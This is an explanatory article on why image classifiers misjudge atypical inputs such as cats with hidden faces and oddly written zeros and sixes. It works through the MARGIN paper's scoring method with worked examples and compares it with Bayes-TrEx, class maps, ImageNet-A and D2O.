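# How image classifiers fail on atypical inputs: hidden faces, unusual poses and odd handwriting

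## The two tasks and what a decision surface is

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Classifiers that do well on ordinary pictures still go wrong on rare ones. The preprint of *MARGIN* (Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2017) reported two small cases. In one, a network had trouble telling cats from dogs when the animal had a hidden face, a contorted body or something in front of it. In the other, a network had trouble with oddly written zeros and sixes. The journal version (2021) kept the hidden faces but replaced the other two traits with animals that face away from the camera.

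The first question is whether hidden faces cause the network's errors or just happen to appear in the pictures chosen for publication. The second is what it would imply about where the network draws the line between cat and dog if they do cause the errors. Both answers depend on what the pictures are like and how a network gets from a picture to an answer.

### The digits and the photographs

MNIST contains 70,000 images of single handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges had assembled it by 1994 from handwriting that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected from Census Bureau employees and high-school students. In an early evaluation of 46 classifiers, the students' digits were much harder to classify, according to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*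 (Wagstaff, 2025). LeCun's group therefore included digits from employees and students in both the training set and the test set, but kept each person's writing to only one of the sets. They scaled each digit to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box and centred it in a 28 × 28 greyscale image, so size and position hardly vary and most of the remaining variety is in the handwriting.

Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the MNIST images back to their writers. The first 5,001 test images come from a pool of 250 students, and the other 4,999 come from only 48 Census employees. The employees wrote neatly, so most of a classifier's mistakes on MNIST are on the teenagers' handwriting. Newman, Kilmer and Horesh (2017), in *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions*, count 5,923 zeros and 5,918 sixes in the training set. The test set has 980 zeros and about as many sixes.

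ImageNet is a collection of photographs, and its benchmark version, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 narrow classes. Anirudh and colleagues used two of them, Tabby Cat and Great Dane, so their "cat against dog" experiment covers only one sort of cat and one breed of dog. Their network, AlexNet, dates from 2012 and had learned to choose among all 1,000 classes, but they looked only at images from these two.

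Photographs vary far more than MNIST digits. An animal can be any size and anywhere in the frame, with furniture in front of it. Standard preparation can also remove part of the animal. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes a test routine that resizes each photograph to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224, which can cut off a head near the edge.

### From pixels to a decision surface

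A network receives an image as a list of numbers. An MNIST digit has 784, one brightness value per pixel, and a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. Each layer of the network computes a new list from the previous one. *Pruning Distorted Images in MNIST Handwritten Digits* (Amarnath and Vinay Kumar, 2023) gives the full dimensions of a small network for MNIST. Three convolutional layers slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each patch matches each filter, which yields 3,136 numbers. The next layer condenses these to 128 numbers, called the feature vector and written φ(x) for an image x. The feature vector is the last layer's only input. The last layer has 128 weights and one offset for each of the ten digits, or 1,290 learned numbers in all. It scores each digit by multiplying every feature by its weight for that digit, then adding up the products and the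 offset. Training adjusts the filters and the weights together until the right digit usually gets the top score.

The newest models have the same two parts. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) describes the common practice of removing the output layer from a network already trained on ImageNet, using the remaining layers to turn each image into a feature vector, and training only a small new final layer on those vectors.

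With just zeros and sixes in play there are two scores, s₀ and s₆. The usual way to turn scores into probabilities, the softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With two classes only the difference between the scores counts:

s = s₆ − s₀ = w·φ(x) + b

p = 1/(1 + exp(−s))

Here w is the list of weights for 6 minus the list for 0, and b is the difference between the two offsets. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result p is the probability of a 6, and 1 − p is the probability of a 0. Confidence is the larger of these two probabilities, so it cannot fall below 0.5.

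For simplicity, suppose the feature vector has only two numbers, one that grows with the length of the stem above the loop and one that grows with the size of the loop. (Features in real networks seldom have such clear meanings.) Let w = (1.5, −2.0) and b = −0.8. A six with features (2.0, 0.5) gets s = 1.5 × 2.0 − 2.0 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 1.2 and p = 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)) ≈ 0.77, so the network answers 6 with confidence 0.77. If the stem is shorter and the features are (1.2, 0.5), s is 0, p is 0.5, and the two scores tie. At (1.0, 0.5), s is −0.3 and the network answers 0 with confidence 0.57.

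The decision surface is the set of all such ties. In the example, every pair of features with 1.5φ₁ − 2.0φ₂ = 0.8 gives equal scores, and these pairs form a straight line with the answer 6 on one side and 0 on the other. With 128 features, the line becomes a flat surface of 127 dimensions. In pixel space the surface is curved, because the layers that compute the features are not linear. It extends through the whole space of possible 28 × 28 images, nearly all of which look like static, but the training images constrain its position only in their own neighbourhood.

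The first six in the example lies 0.48 from the line, measured in features (the score of 1.2 divided by 2.5, the length of w). This distance doesn't show how much the pixels would have to change to flip the answer, which depends on all the layers that compute the features. The confidence of 0.77 comes from a formula and is not a measured success rate. Checking whether 77 in 100 such images are sixes would require counting them.

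AlexNet scores 1,000 classes, so where Tabby Cat and Great Dane tie, a third class may outscore both. Crossing the surface changes AlexNet's prediction from one animal to the other only where these two classes outscore the remaining 998.

### Four kinds of difficult image

A wrong or shaky answer can have several unrelated causes, which people often lump together.

| Kind of image | What sets it apart | A digit | An animal |
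|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical input | People agree on the class, but the training data hold few images like it | A zero whose closing stroke overshoots and leaves a tail at the top | A tabby cat from behind, with its head out of sight |
| Ambiguous image | Careful people disagree on the class | A loop with a stub of a stem, a 6 to some readers and a 0 to others | A close-up of striped brown fur, which could be a tabby's or a brindle Great Dane's |
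| Image from outside both classes | Neither answer is right | A 7 | A fountain |
| Adversarial example | Someone altered the input on purpose to get a wrong answer | An ordinary 6 with small pixel changes that turn the answer into 0 | An ordinary photograph of a Great Dane, altered too slightly for the eye to notice, that comes out as Tabby Cat |

Atypical and ambiguous inputs have different remedies. *Class-Wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty and Detect Label Mistakes* (Marks, Griffin and Corso, 2024) uses an older account of what makes classification hard: classes that are ambiguous in themselves, a boundary with a complicated shape, and too few samples. Atypical inputs belong mostly under "too few samples", so more photographs of cats from behind should help with cats from behind. More photographs will not help with an image that people cannot classify either, though context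 might. For example, Wagstaff prints the number 62985, in which the last digit is labelled 5 but could pass for a 9. If all five digits come from the same writer, a reader can compare it with the clear 9 in the middle and grow more confident that it is something else.

Sources disagree about how many MNIST digits are ambiguous in this sense. Amarnath and Vinay Kumar say that both people and algorithms struggle to tell apart certain pairs, including 6 and 0, 4 and 9, and 1 and 7. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), humans recognise essentially all the digits in MNIST. If the textbook is right, the strange zeros and sixes in *MARGIN* are mostly atypical and a better classifier should get them right, but if Amarnath and Vinay Kumar are closer to the truth, some of those digits have no right answer.

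An image that belongs to neither class can lie far from the decision surface. A 7 has a long stroke and no loop, so in the two-feature example it might have features (2.4, 0.1), which give a score of 2.6. The network has no output for "neither", so it classifies the 7 as a 6 with confidence 0.93, well above its confidence for the genuine six.

This is also why "hard for the classifier" and "near the decision surface" are separate claims. Anirudh and colleagues treat them as one, calling their confusing images the closest to the boundary "by definition". Marks and colleagues are more careful. They rank images by how well each fits its own class compared with the nearest rival class, and say that their hardest images are often, but not always, near a boundary between classes.

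Unlike other atypical inputs, adversarial examples are made deliberately, but they can be statistically hard to tell from natural oddities. In a separate experiment, Anirudh and colleagues altered 1,000 of 2,000 MNIST images with two well-known attacks and tried to identify the altered ones by how unusual they were. This mostly worked, but where the scores of altered and untouched images overlapped, the images were extremely rare to begin with. Such a detector can therefore flag an oddly written zero as tampered with even if nobody altered it.

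### How accurate current models are

Image classifiers have improved since AlexNet. On MNIST, accuracy reached 99.87% in 2021, or 13 errors in 10,000 digits, so Wagstaff calls the task effectively solved. Small everyday networks do somewhat worse. Three convolutional networks that Wagstaff trained misread between 0.83% and 1.40% of the test digits, and the best of them misread 2.99% of five-digit ZIP codes, since one wrong digit makes the whole code wrong. Accuracy on the public test set may also slightly overstate how well classifiers read new digits. Yadav and Bottou trained a version of LeNet5, a design from the 1990s, that misread 0.82% of the public test digits but 1.08% of 50,000 further digits that they had reconstructed from the NIST originals.

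Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is the share of test images whose highest-scoring class matches the recorded label. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes it as still the most widely reported number in visual recognition. A common test freezes a model's feature vectors and trains a single linear layer on them. This is the w·φ(x) + b classifier with 1,000 classes instead of two. On this test, *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports 83.56% for DINOv3-B/16, a general-purpose vision model from Meta. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% for its best model and claims a record for this kind of test, but not for ImageNet classifiers in general.

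Some of the missing points come from the dataset, since ImageNet contains label errors and many of its photographs show things from several classes. The same DINOv3 classifier scores 88.65% with ReaL, a revised set of labels that can accept more than one answer for an image. Part of that gain comes from accepting more answers, so it does not measure how many of the original "errors" were correct. The score drops to 74.92% on ImageNetV2, a second test set covering the same 1,000 classes that Recht and colleagues collected in 2019, which means the classifier gets about one photograph in four wrong.

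Cats and dogs are among the easier subjects, and a current model probably classifies nearly every clear photograph of either correctly. DINOv3 with a trained linear layer reaches 96.54% accuracy on Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, and telling a cat from a dog should be easier than telling one breed of dog from another. High average accuracy can still hide a weakness on rare views. If cats seen from behind made up 1% of the test photographs and a model misclassified half of them, its overall accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point.

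## How the confusing cats, dogs, zeros and sixes were found

Anirudh and colleagues found their confusing images by ranking images with MARGIN (Model Analysis and Reasoning using Graph-based Interpretability) and printing a selection, not by collecting the networks' mistakes. A high score could indicate closeness to the decision surface, a likely error or something else, and its meaning determines what the pictures are evidence of. The arithmetic behind the score is short enough to check by hand.

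MARGIN is a general method in which the user chooses a set of items to compare, links similar ones in a graph and gives each a number that expresses a hypothesis about it. MARGIN then picks out the items whose numbers differ most from those of their neighbors in the graph. Anirudh and colleagues use it to choose typical samples from a dataset, find wrong labels and detect adversarial examples, among other tasks. For the cats and dogs, the items are photographs, and each photograph's number is the share of similar photographs that have the other label.

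### From feature vectors to a score

The calculation starts with a feature vector for every image. For the animals, Anirudh and colleagues used the output of AlexNet's penultimate layer. For the digits, they used the "latent space" of a convolutional network trained on MNIST, which is the output of one of its inner layers.

The next step links each image to its nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar feature vectors. The 2021 versions use k = 30 neighbours. The links run both ways, so an image that is among the nearest neighbours of many others can have more than 30 links. Only images from the two classes are linked, so a tabby's neighbours are all tabbies and Great Danes, even if AlexNet's features put it closer to a third class, such as another kind of cat.

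Using 30 neighbours is a judgement call. Anirudh and colleagues found that 20 to 40 worked well in all their case studies and that the results were not very sensitive to the exact number. A larger neighbourhood averages over more of the dataset, and a very small one may do hardly any smoothing.

Each image i then gets a value f(i), the share of its neighbours that have a different label:

f(i) = (neighbours with a different label) / (all neighbours)

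A tabby with 6 Great Danes among its 30 neighbours has f = 6/30 = 0.2. *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs* (2020) uses much the same quantity to describe a whole dataset. It adds up the weights of all links between samples of different classes, and a small total means that the network's features separate the classes. If all links have the same weight and every image has the same number of links, this total is proportional to the sum of f(i) over all images.

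MARGIN goes one step further and compares each f(i) with the average of f over the image's neighbours, written (Af)(i). The score is the squared difference:

I(i) = (f(i) − (Af)(i))²

The idea comes from signal processing, where a high-pass filter removes the slow changes in a signal and keeps the abrupt ones. On a graph, a quantity changes slowly if neighbours have similar values. Subtracting the neighbours' average removes the slow changes, so a large score marks an image whose f differs a lot from that average.

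### Three cats

The numbers below are invented, but they show which images the formula puts on top.

| Cat | f | Average f of its neighbours | Score I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among other cats | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| In a broad zone where cats and dogs mix | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.0025 |
| Alone among dogs | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |

The cat in the mixed zone gets the same score as the cat that has only cats around it, even though half of the images like it are dogs and most people would call it a borderline case. The scores match because the neighbours of the cat in the mixed zone are in the same position as it is. The cat alone among dogs scores 225 times as high as each of the other two.

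An image on a thin, clean border scores higher than one on a broad border. Suppose the images are in a row, with all the cats on the left and all the dogs on the right, and each image's neighbours are the fifteen on either side. The last cat before the dogs has f = 0.5. f falls steadily to 0 over the fifteen cats to its left, and falls the same way on the dogs' side. The average f around the last cat is 0.25, so its score is (0.5 − 0.25)² = 0.0625. That is 25 times the score of the cat in the mixed zone, but only a ninth of the score of the cat alone among dogs.

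These results arise because Anirudh and colleagues filtered the share of neighbours that disagree with an image's label, rather than the labels themselves. They expected a more smoothly varying quantity to give more robust results. If they had used the labels, with 0 for cat and 1 for dog, the difference between an image's label and the average label around it would be, apart from its sign, the share of neighbours that disagree, so the score would be f². The cat in the mixed zone would get 0.25, a quarter of the score of the cat alone among dogs. Because MARGIN computes the share first and then subtracts the average of the shares, most images in the mixed zone score close to zero.

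Squaring discards the sign of the difference, so an image can also score highly because it has less disagreement around it than its neighbours have. For example, a cat with f = 0, whose neighbours are all cats, scores 0.09 if those neighbours average 0.3. That is higher than the score of the last cat before a clean border.

### The printed code

The paper also includes a few lines of Python, and these do not match the formula. The code differs between versions as well.

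The code printed in Anirudh and colleagues' January 2021 preprint divides the neighbour term by the number of neighbours twice, once while normalising the links and once afterwards. If every image has exactly 30 links of equal weight, the code subtracts only a thirtieth of the neighbourhood average. The three cats then get about 0.002, 0.485 and 0.99, close to their plain f. The code also takes the absolute value where the formula squares, and it rescales all scores so that the largest is 1, but neither step changes the order. As printed, the code ranks images roughly by how many of their neighbours disagree.

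The code that Anirudh and colleagues print in the journal replaces each image's f with a neighbourhood average, then subtracts the average of those averages. The value used in the subtraction is therefore 0.25 for the cat alone among dogs, instead of its own f of 1, and 0.45 for the cat in the mixed zone. With the double division included, the results are roughly 0.008 and 0.015, which reverses the order of the two cats.

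So the formula and the January 2021 code rank the isolated cat first, while the journal's code ranks the borderline cat first. Anirudh and colleagues don't say which calculation they used to choose the published pictures. Their experiment with wrong labels, described below, makes it unlikely that they used the journal's code.

### What the pictures showed

The journal version reports that AlexNet "gets confused whenever the animal's face is not visible", or when the animal faces away from the camera. Anirudh and colleagues call this reasonable because cats and dogs "share a lot of semantic similarity". That explanation is weak, since two breeds of dog would share far more. A better one might be that AlexNet relies on faces, which would fit a saliency map elsewhere in the paper that highlights a tabby's mouth and whiskers. For the digits, the paper reports only that the examples show atypical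 ways of writing 0 and 6.

The January 2021 preprint describes the animals in the same words. An animal facing away from the camera usually has its face hidden too, so the two conditions largely apply to the same photographs. Neither text reports how many of the pictures meet these conditions.

"Whenever" is also too strong for this kind of study. Anirudh and colleagues started from high-scoring pictures and noticed hidden faces among them. To claim that a hidden face confuses the network, they would have had to start from the pictures with hidden faces and count how many scored high, which requires the base rate of hidden faces.

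### Are these the images closest to the decision surface?

Anirudh and colleagues look for images that the classifier is likely to get wrong. A classifier gets an image wrong when the image is on the wrong side of the decision surface, at any distance. The images nearest the surface get answers with confidence close to 0.5, but many of those answers are right, and the most confident mistakes are the images farthest from the surface on the wrong side. So even before MARGIN is applied, the images likely to be misclassified are not "by definition" the ones closest to the surface.

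In the two-feature classifier for zeros and sixes, with weights (1.5, −2.0) and offset −0.8, a zero with a long stem and a tiny loop might have features (3.0, 0.2). Its score is 1.5 × 3.0 − 2.0 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 3.3, so the network classifies it as a 6 with confidence 0.96. The zero lies 1.32 from the line, almost three times as far as the genuine six at (2.0, 0.5), which lies 0.48 away. If its neighbours are all sixes, it has f = 1 and probably a very high MARGIN score. A zero written slightly less like a six would be closer to the line and, with some other zeros around it, would have a lower MARGIN score.

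MARGIN cannot measure the distance to the decision surface because it uses only the feature vectors and the recorded labels, not the weights and offsets of the final layer. Replacing AlexNet's last layer with a different one would move the surface, perhaps a long way, but leave every MARGIN score the same. Later methods can also use the classifier's predictions. *GraphCleaner* (2023), which looks for wrong labels in datasets that already come as graphs, compares each label with the labels around it, as MARGIN does, and also with the classifier's predictions for the same neighbourhood.

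The claim is plausible as a rule of thumb. Training adjusts the features and the final layer together, so the surface should run mostly between the two classes, and neighbourhoods with both labels should often straddle it. Anirudh and colleagues similarly say that confusing samples probably lie in regions where the network's predictions are uncertain. But the claim is a guess about AlexNet's features and isn't true by definition. Checking it would take one extra calculation per image, dividing the difference between the Tabby Cat and Great Dane scores by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The paper doesn't report this check.

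### The experiment with flipped labels

Another experiment in the same paper gives the best evidence on what MARGIN finds. Anirudh and colleagues took two datasets with two classes each, flipped 10% of the labels at random and tested how quickly a person who checks the highest-scoring samples first would find the flipped ones. They used the same f and filter as for the confusing images, but 20 neighbours instead of 30, and noted that results were also stable with 30 or 40.

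One dataset was Enron Spam, with 4,138 emails, about 70% of them legitimate. Anirudh and colleagues described each email by how it used the 500 most frequent words, then condensed those 500 numbers to 100. The other dataset was a random set of 3,000 photographs from a cat-and-dog collection on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. They represented each photograph by a feature vector from AlexNet's penultimate layer. They repeated the experiment ten times and averaged the results.

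Checking the top 30% of the emails, about 1,240, uncovered some 390 of the 414 flipped labels, or nearly 95%. Roughly two out of three emails checked were labeled correctly. Checking emails at random would find 30% of the flipped labels, and a perfect ranking would find them all within the first 10%. The main competitor was influence functions, a technique Koh and Liang proposed in 2017 to find wrong labels by estimating how much each training sample affects a model's predictions. MARGIN beat it by nearly 10 percentage points on the emails and by more on the cats and dogs.

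MARGIN is evidently good at finding wrong labels. Anirudh and colleagues report that it strongly tended to select samples farther from the classification boundary, but a few paragraphs later in the journal text they claim that the same score picks out the images closest to the boundary.

The formula predicts the preference for samples far from the border between classes, because a wrong label raises the score there but has little effect where the classes mix. If 10% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, a mislabelled cat deep among other cats has f = 0.9, since about 90% of its neighbours are labelled "cat" and it is not. Its correctly labelled neighbours have f near 0.1 and the few mislabelled ones have f near 0.9, so their average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The mislabelled cat's score is therefore (0.9 − 0.18)² ≈ 0.52, while a correctly labelled cat in the same place gets (0.1 − 0.18)²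 ≈ 0.006. Where cats and dogs mix evenly, about half of a sample's neighbours have a different label whether or not its own label is wrong, so f and its average both stay near 0.5 and the score stays near 0.

The same example suggests that the experiments didn't use the code in the journal. If the code smooths f first, the mislabelled cat and its correctly labelled neighbour both enter the subtraction with about 0.18, so the ranking barely separates them. That seems unlikely to recover 95% of the flipped labels. The experiments more likely used the formula itself, or something close to the January 2021 code, and the published cats and dogs probably came from the same calculation. The formula and the January 2021 code both rank isolated images highest.

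The case study on confusing images involved no flipped labels, so something else must have isolated the high-scoring ones. Anirudh and colleagues prefer the explanation that the label is right but the network has computed features that belong among the other class, perhaps because the photograph shows no face. The label may also have been wrong in the original dataset. MARGIN gives both cases the same score, so only someone who looks at the picture can tell which explanation is right. *LaplaceConfidence* (2023) also links training samples by their penultimate-layer features, but treats a mismatch between a sample's label and its neighbours' as a sign of a bad label. It searches for the set of labels that makes neighbours in the graph agree as far as possible, and flags an original label if the fitted labels give it a low probability. It would therefore flag a correctly labelled cat whose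 features put it among Great Danes.

Anirudh and colleagues give a broader account of high-scoring samples in a third experiment, on 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. They compared the digits pixel by pixel, and f measured how much adding a given digit changes the dataset's overall distribution. They call the high-scoring samples "criticisms" and say that these are often boundary cases, outliers and samples from thinly covered regions. That would describe the confusing cats and dogs more accurately than "closest to the boundary". A simple classifier trained only on MARGIN's criticisms made significantly more errors than one trained on an earlier method's criticisms. This is reasonable evidence that MARGIN's criticisms are unrepresentative, but it doesn't validate the ranking of the zeros and sixes, which used a different f and a different graph.

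### What the case study leaves out

Most of the other experiments in the paper include a baseline and measured results, but the study of confusing images has only two rows of pictures and a few sentences. The paper doesn't report how many tabbies and Great Danes were in the graph, or whether those photographs were in AlexNet's training data. It also omits each network's accuracy on its two classes, the number of errors and the confidences, so a reader can't tell whether AlexNet got any of the printed animals wrong. A cat could have a high score and still be classified correctly and confidently, since the final layer may separate the two classes even where the nearest neighbours do not.

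There is also no comparison group. Ten low-scoring photographs next to the high-scoring ones would have given a rough idea of whether hidden faces are unusual in these classes. Anirudh and colleagues describe the printed images as a "selected subset" of those that characterise the decision surfaces, but don't say how they selected them. They may have printed the highest-ranked images, or picked the ones that best illustrated a pattern they had already noticed. They also don't describe the convolutional network used for the digits in enough detail to rebuild it.

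Nobody appears to have repeated either study with a newer network, although the graphs are small enough to build. Anirudh and colleagues name graph construction as one of the main bottlenecks for large datasets, but the MNIST training set has only 11,841 zeros and sixes, and two ImageNet classes make a much smaller graph. A newer network could well give a different result, because the graph depends on the network's features. If a current model places a cat seen from behind among the other cats, that cat's f drops to 0 and its score falls almost to zero, regardless of where AlexNet placed it.

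## Other ways to collect images that a classifier gets wrong

MARGIN collects difficult images using feature vectors and labels, without the classifier's predictions. Most other methods start from those predictions. The simplest is to run the classifier on a labelled test set and keep every image where the prediction differs from the label.

### Errors and doubtful answers

Listing a classifier's test errors takes minutes, but the list is short if the classifier is good. A network that misclassifies 1% of MNIST makes about 20 errors on the nearly 2,000 zeros and sixes in the test set, and only some of those errors turn a 0 into a 6 or the reverse. The list can't show failures on kinds of image that the test set lacks, and it includes images that the classifier got right but that were mislabeled.

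Listing a classifier's low-confidence answers requires no labels, so it also works on new images. But the list misses confident errors, such as the long-stemmed zero that the two-feature classifier classifies as a 6 with confidence 0.96. Someone who checks the least confident answers first would see the genuine six, at 0.77, and might well stop before reaching the zero.

Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes-TrEx*, listed both the doubtful answers and the confident errors of a network trained on MNIST. Among 10,000 test digits, they found only 12 for which the network gave each of two classes a probability between 40% and 60%. They also found 84 errors made with at least 85% confidence, none of which could appear on the list of doubtful answers. On Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing, they found 162 doubtful answers and 802 confident errors.

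Booth and colleagues then judged that 60 of the 84 confident errors had the wrong label, which leaves 24 real mistakes. The figure of 60 seems too high. A classifier from 2021 disagrees with only 13 of the 10,000 test labels, so it must agree with at least 47 of the 60 labels they judged wrong. Many of the 60 are probably digits that careful readers would disagree about.

### Class maps

*Class maps for visualizing classification results* (Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2021) plots one dot for each image of a class, to separate misread digits that are borderline between two classes from those that look like nothing else in the dataset. A list of errors alone doesn't show this difference.

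The vertical axis is the probability of the alternative class, or PAC:

PAC = p_alt / (p_given + p_alt)

Here p_given is the probability that the classifier assigns to the labelled class, and p_alt is the highest probability it assigns to any other class. If PAC is above 0.5, the classifier gets the image wrong. The long-stemmed zero has a PAC of 0.96, so it would appear at the top of the map. With two classes and a nearest-neighbour classifier, PAC is the share of an image's neighbours that have the other label, which is MARGIN's f before the filter.

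The horizontal axis shows an image's farness, which is the share of images in its labelled class that are no farther from the class than it is. An image with a farness of 0.99 is farther from the class than nearly all others with its label. The distance depends on the classifier. An image whose farness exceeds 0.99 for every class gets a black border to show that it fits none of them.

Raymaekers and colleagues tried this on MNIST with quadratic discriminant analysis, an older statistical method that treats each class as one roughly elliptical cloud of points. They first reduced each image's 784 pixels to 50 numbers. The classifier misclassified about 4% of the digits.

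The classifier got 151 of the 5,958 images of the digit 2 wrong. Most of the dots on the map, including some of the misclassified ones, had unremarkable farness, so a 2 could be fairly typical by the classifier's own measure of distance and still be classified as another digit. The marked examples were mostly very badly written. Two could have been the top part of a 3, and one was almost a closed circle, which the classifier read as a 0. Two others were far from every class, and one of those didn't look like a digit.

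The map for the digit 0 includes the confusion that *MARGIN* studied. Two zeros had a high PAC for the digit 6 because the writer had not quite closed the circle, but they still looked a lot like zeros and had fairly low farness. Some flat zeros written with thick strokes were atypical, with high farness, but were classified correctly, so a list of errors would have left them out.

Class maps can also reveal a group of related failures. The classifier misclassified 306 of the 6,742 images of the digit 1. It labeled 104 of those as 2s, and these 104 were close together on the map. Most had a horizontal stroke at the bottom, which is rare among the 1s in MNIST.

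A class map needs labels, class probabilities and a suitable distance measure, and it can show only images already in the dataset. These particular maps also describe a weak classifier. Small convolutional networks make about a quarter as many errors on MNIST, so they probably classify many of the marked digits correctly. A map for such a network would need that network's own probabilities and feature vectors.

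### Generating images with a chosen confidence

If the test set has only 12 doubtful digits, one way to get more is to generate them. Bayes-TrEx, the method that Booth and colleagues propose, looks for images that are plausible as handwriting and also get a chosen answer from the classifier, such as 50% for 1 and 50% for 7. The sampling target is

p(image | answer = target) ∝ p(image) × p(answer = target | image)

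The first factor on the right is how likely the image is under a generative model of digits. The second is 1 if the classifier gives exactly the target answer and 0 otherwise. Almost no image gets exactly 50% and 50%, so a random search would find nothing. Booth and colleagues therefore replace the second factor with a bell curve of width σ = 0.05, which favours images whose answers are close to the target.

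For an even split, the two probabilities should be equal, and the smaller should exceed every other class's probability by 0.5. Suppose an image gets 0.55 for 1, 0.45 for 7 and 0 for every other class. The difference of 0.10 is two widths from its target of 0, and the lead of 0.45 is one width from its target of 0.5. The image's weight is exp(−2²/2 − 1²/2) ≈ 0.08 times that of a perfect tie, so it comes up as often as a perfect tie only if it is about 12 times as likely under the generative model. An ordinary digit that gets 0.99 for one class will almost never come up.

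The generative model turns a short list of random numbers into an image. The sampler changes those numbers step by step and tends to keep changes that bring the classifier's output closer to the target, such as equal probabilities for two digits. Booth and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each target. In the samples for 1 and 7, the classifier gave each digit an average probability of 0.49. They found images that the classifier split about evenly between two digits for 38 of the 45 possible pairs, but none for 0 and 7. The test set had such images for 10 pairs.

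People could read some of these digits easily even though the classifier was split between answers. When Booth and colleagues asked for images to which the classifier gave all ten digits equal probability, the results were blurry and didn't look very realistic. People's answers to generated zeros and sixes are covered with the handwriting experiments.

Blur also mattered for the pairs. The successful samples came from a variational autoencoder, a generative model that tends to produce soft images. Sampling rarely worked with a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose digits are sharper and more realistic. To find out why, Booth and colleagues trained a classifier to split its answer between each digit and the next. Sampling from the same GAN then succeeded for all ten pairs they tried. They concluded that the ordinary classifier rarely splits its answer on sharp, realistic digits, which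 fits with there being only 12 doubtful images in the test set. Even-split samples are therefore rather unrepresentative of the real handwriting that the classifier gets wrong.

To find confident errors, Booth and colleagues trained a GAN on every digit except one and used it to find images that the classifier confidently assigned to the missing digit. With zeros left out, the samples classified as 0 were sixes. Thin eights were classified as 1, and some styles of 6 and 9 as 4. This method only works if the GAN never draws the missing digit. A GAN trained without zeros might still produce a six with hardly any stem, which many people would call a 0, so someone has to check the samples for such cases.

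Sampling can find failures that a test set lacks. In a test on computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, none of the 15,000 test images made the classifier wrongly report two cylinders with high confidence, but sampling with Bayes-TrEx produced scenes that did. The method doesn't show how often such failures occur in practice. Booth and colleagues say it is also limited to generative models with few input numbers, which makes it much better suited to digits than to photographs of cats.

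### Photographs that defeated one model

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected real photographs instead. Their dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images from 200 ImageNet classes. Nobody altered the images, so they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, despite the paper's title.

Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and filtered them with two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They tried ten crops of each photograph and discarded the photograph if the networks classified any crop correctly or if either network gave the right class more than 15% confidence. Next they kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, because some, such as Persian cat with lynx, came up too often. Finally they picked clear images of a single class by hand. For dragonflies,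 they started with 81,413 photographs. The networks' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and they chose 80 of those.

The two networks used as filters score almost zero on ImageNet-A because it excludes the images they classified correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, AlexNet 1.77%, and the larger ResNet-152 6.05%. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, scored highest in the comparison, at 28.2%. Typical classifiers score 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would get about 90% of ImageNet-A right.

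These scores are good evidence that different networks share weaknesses, but they don't fairly compare ResNet-50 with the rest. Suppose two models each misclassify 10% of a large collection of photographs and share half of their errors. On a test set made of the first model's errors, the first model has 0% accuracy and the second has 50%. A test set made of the second model's errors reverses the scores, even though the models are equally accurate on the full collection.

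The newly trained ResNet-50 has the same handicap to a lesser degree, because it shares the filters' design and training data and probably makes many of the same mistakes. This may partly explain why it barely beats AlexNet, a much weaker model on ordinary photographs, though both scores are so close to zero that they could not differ much. DeiT-base is probably better than ResNet-50 on hard photographs, but some of its 26-point lead comes from being less like the filters. Testing both models on a second set, made up of photographs that DeiT-base gets wrong, would show how much of the lead comes from this.

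Borji (2023), in *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, argues that datasets like ImageNet-A underestimate how well models perform in general, because they keep only images that a model got wrong. His own dataset, D2O, has 8,060 images in 36 categories, 29 of which overlap with ImageNet. He searched the web for odd versions of common things and added pictures from image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. He kept both easy and hard images and did not use any model's errors to select them.

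| | D2O | 11 classes of ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models, top-1 | about 30% | about 5% |
| Best of the ten | about 60% | about 40% |

The best model on both was a large ResNeXt trained on billions of social media pictures and their hashtags. Its score of 40% is higher than any that Hendrycks and colleagues reported, but it was measured on only 393 images, and the model dates from 2018. Current models almost certainly do much better.

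Borji also cropped the ImageNet-A photographs to the object being classified. Accuracy rose in every category, even though the crops had low resolution, so some of the difficulty comes from clutter around the object. Anyone who uses ImageNet-A to study hidden faces or strange poses would first have to separate out the effect of clutter.

Microsoft's object detector labelled 104 of D2O's 407 cat pictures "cat" or "Persian cat", about one in four. Its accuracy rises to only about 55% if "animal" and "mammal" also count as correct. But D2O includes drawings, sculptures and other artistic images, so these results are weak evidence of how well the detector recognises photographs of real cats with their faces hidden. Borji describes D2O as a test of average performance, which is doubtful because the collection deliberately favours odd images. Scores on D2O depend on which images the collector found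 odd, just as scores on ImageNet-A depend on which images ResNet-50 got wrong.

### Finding what the errors have in common

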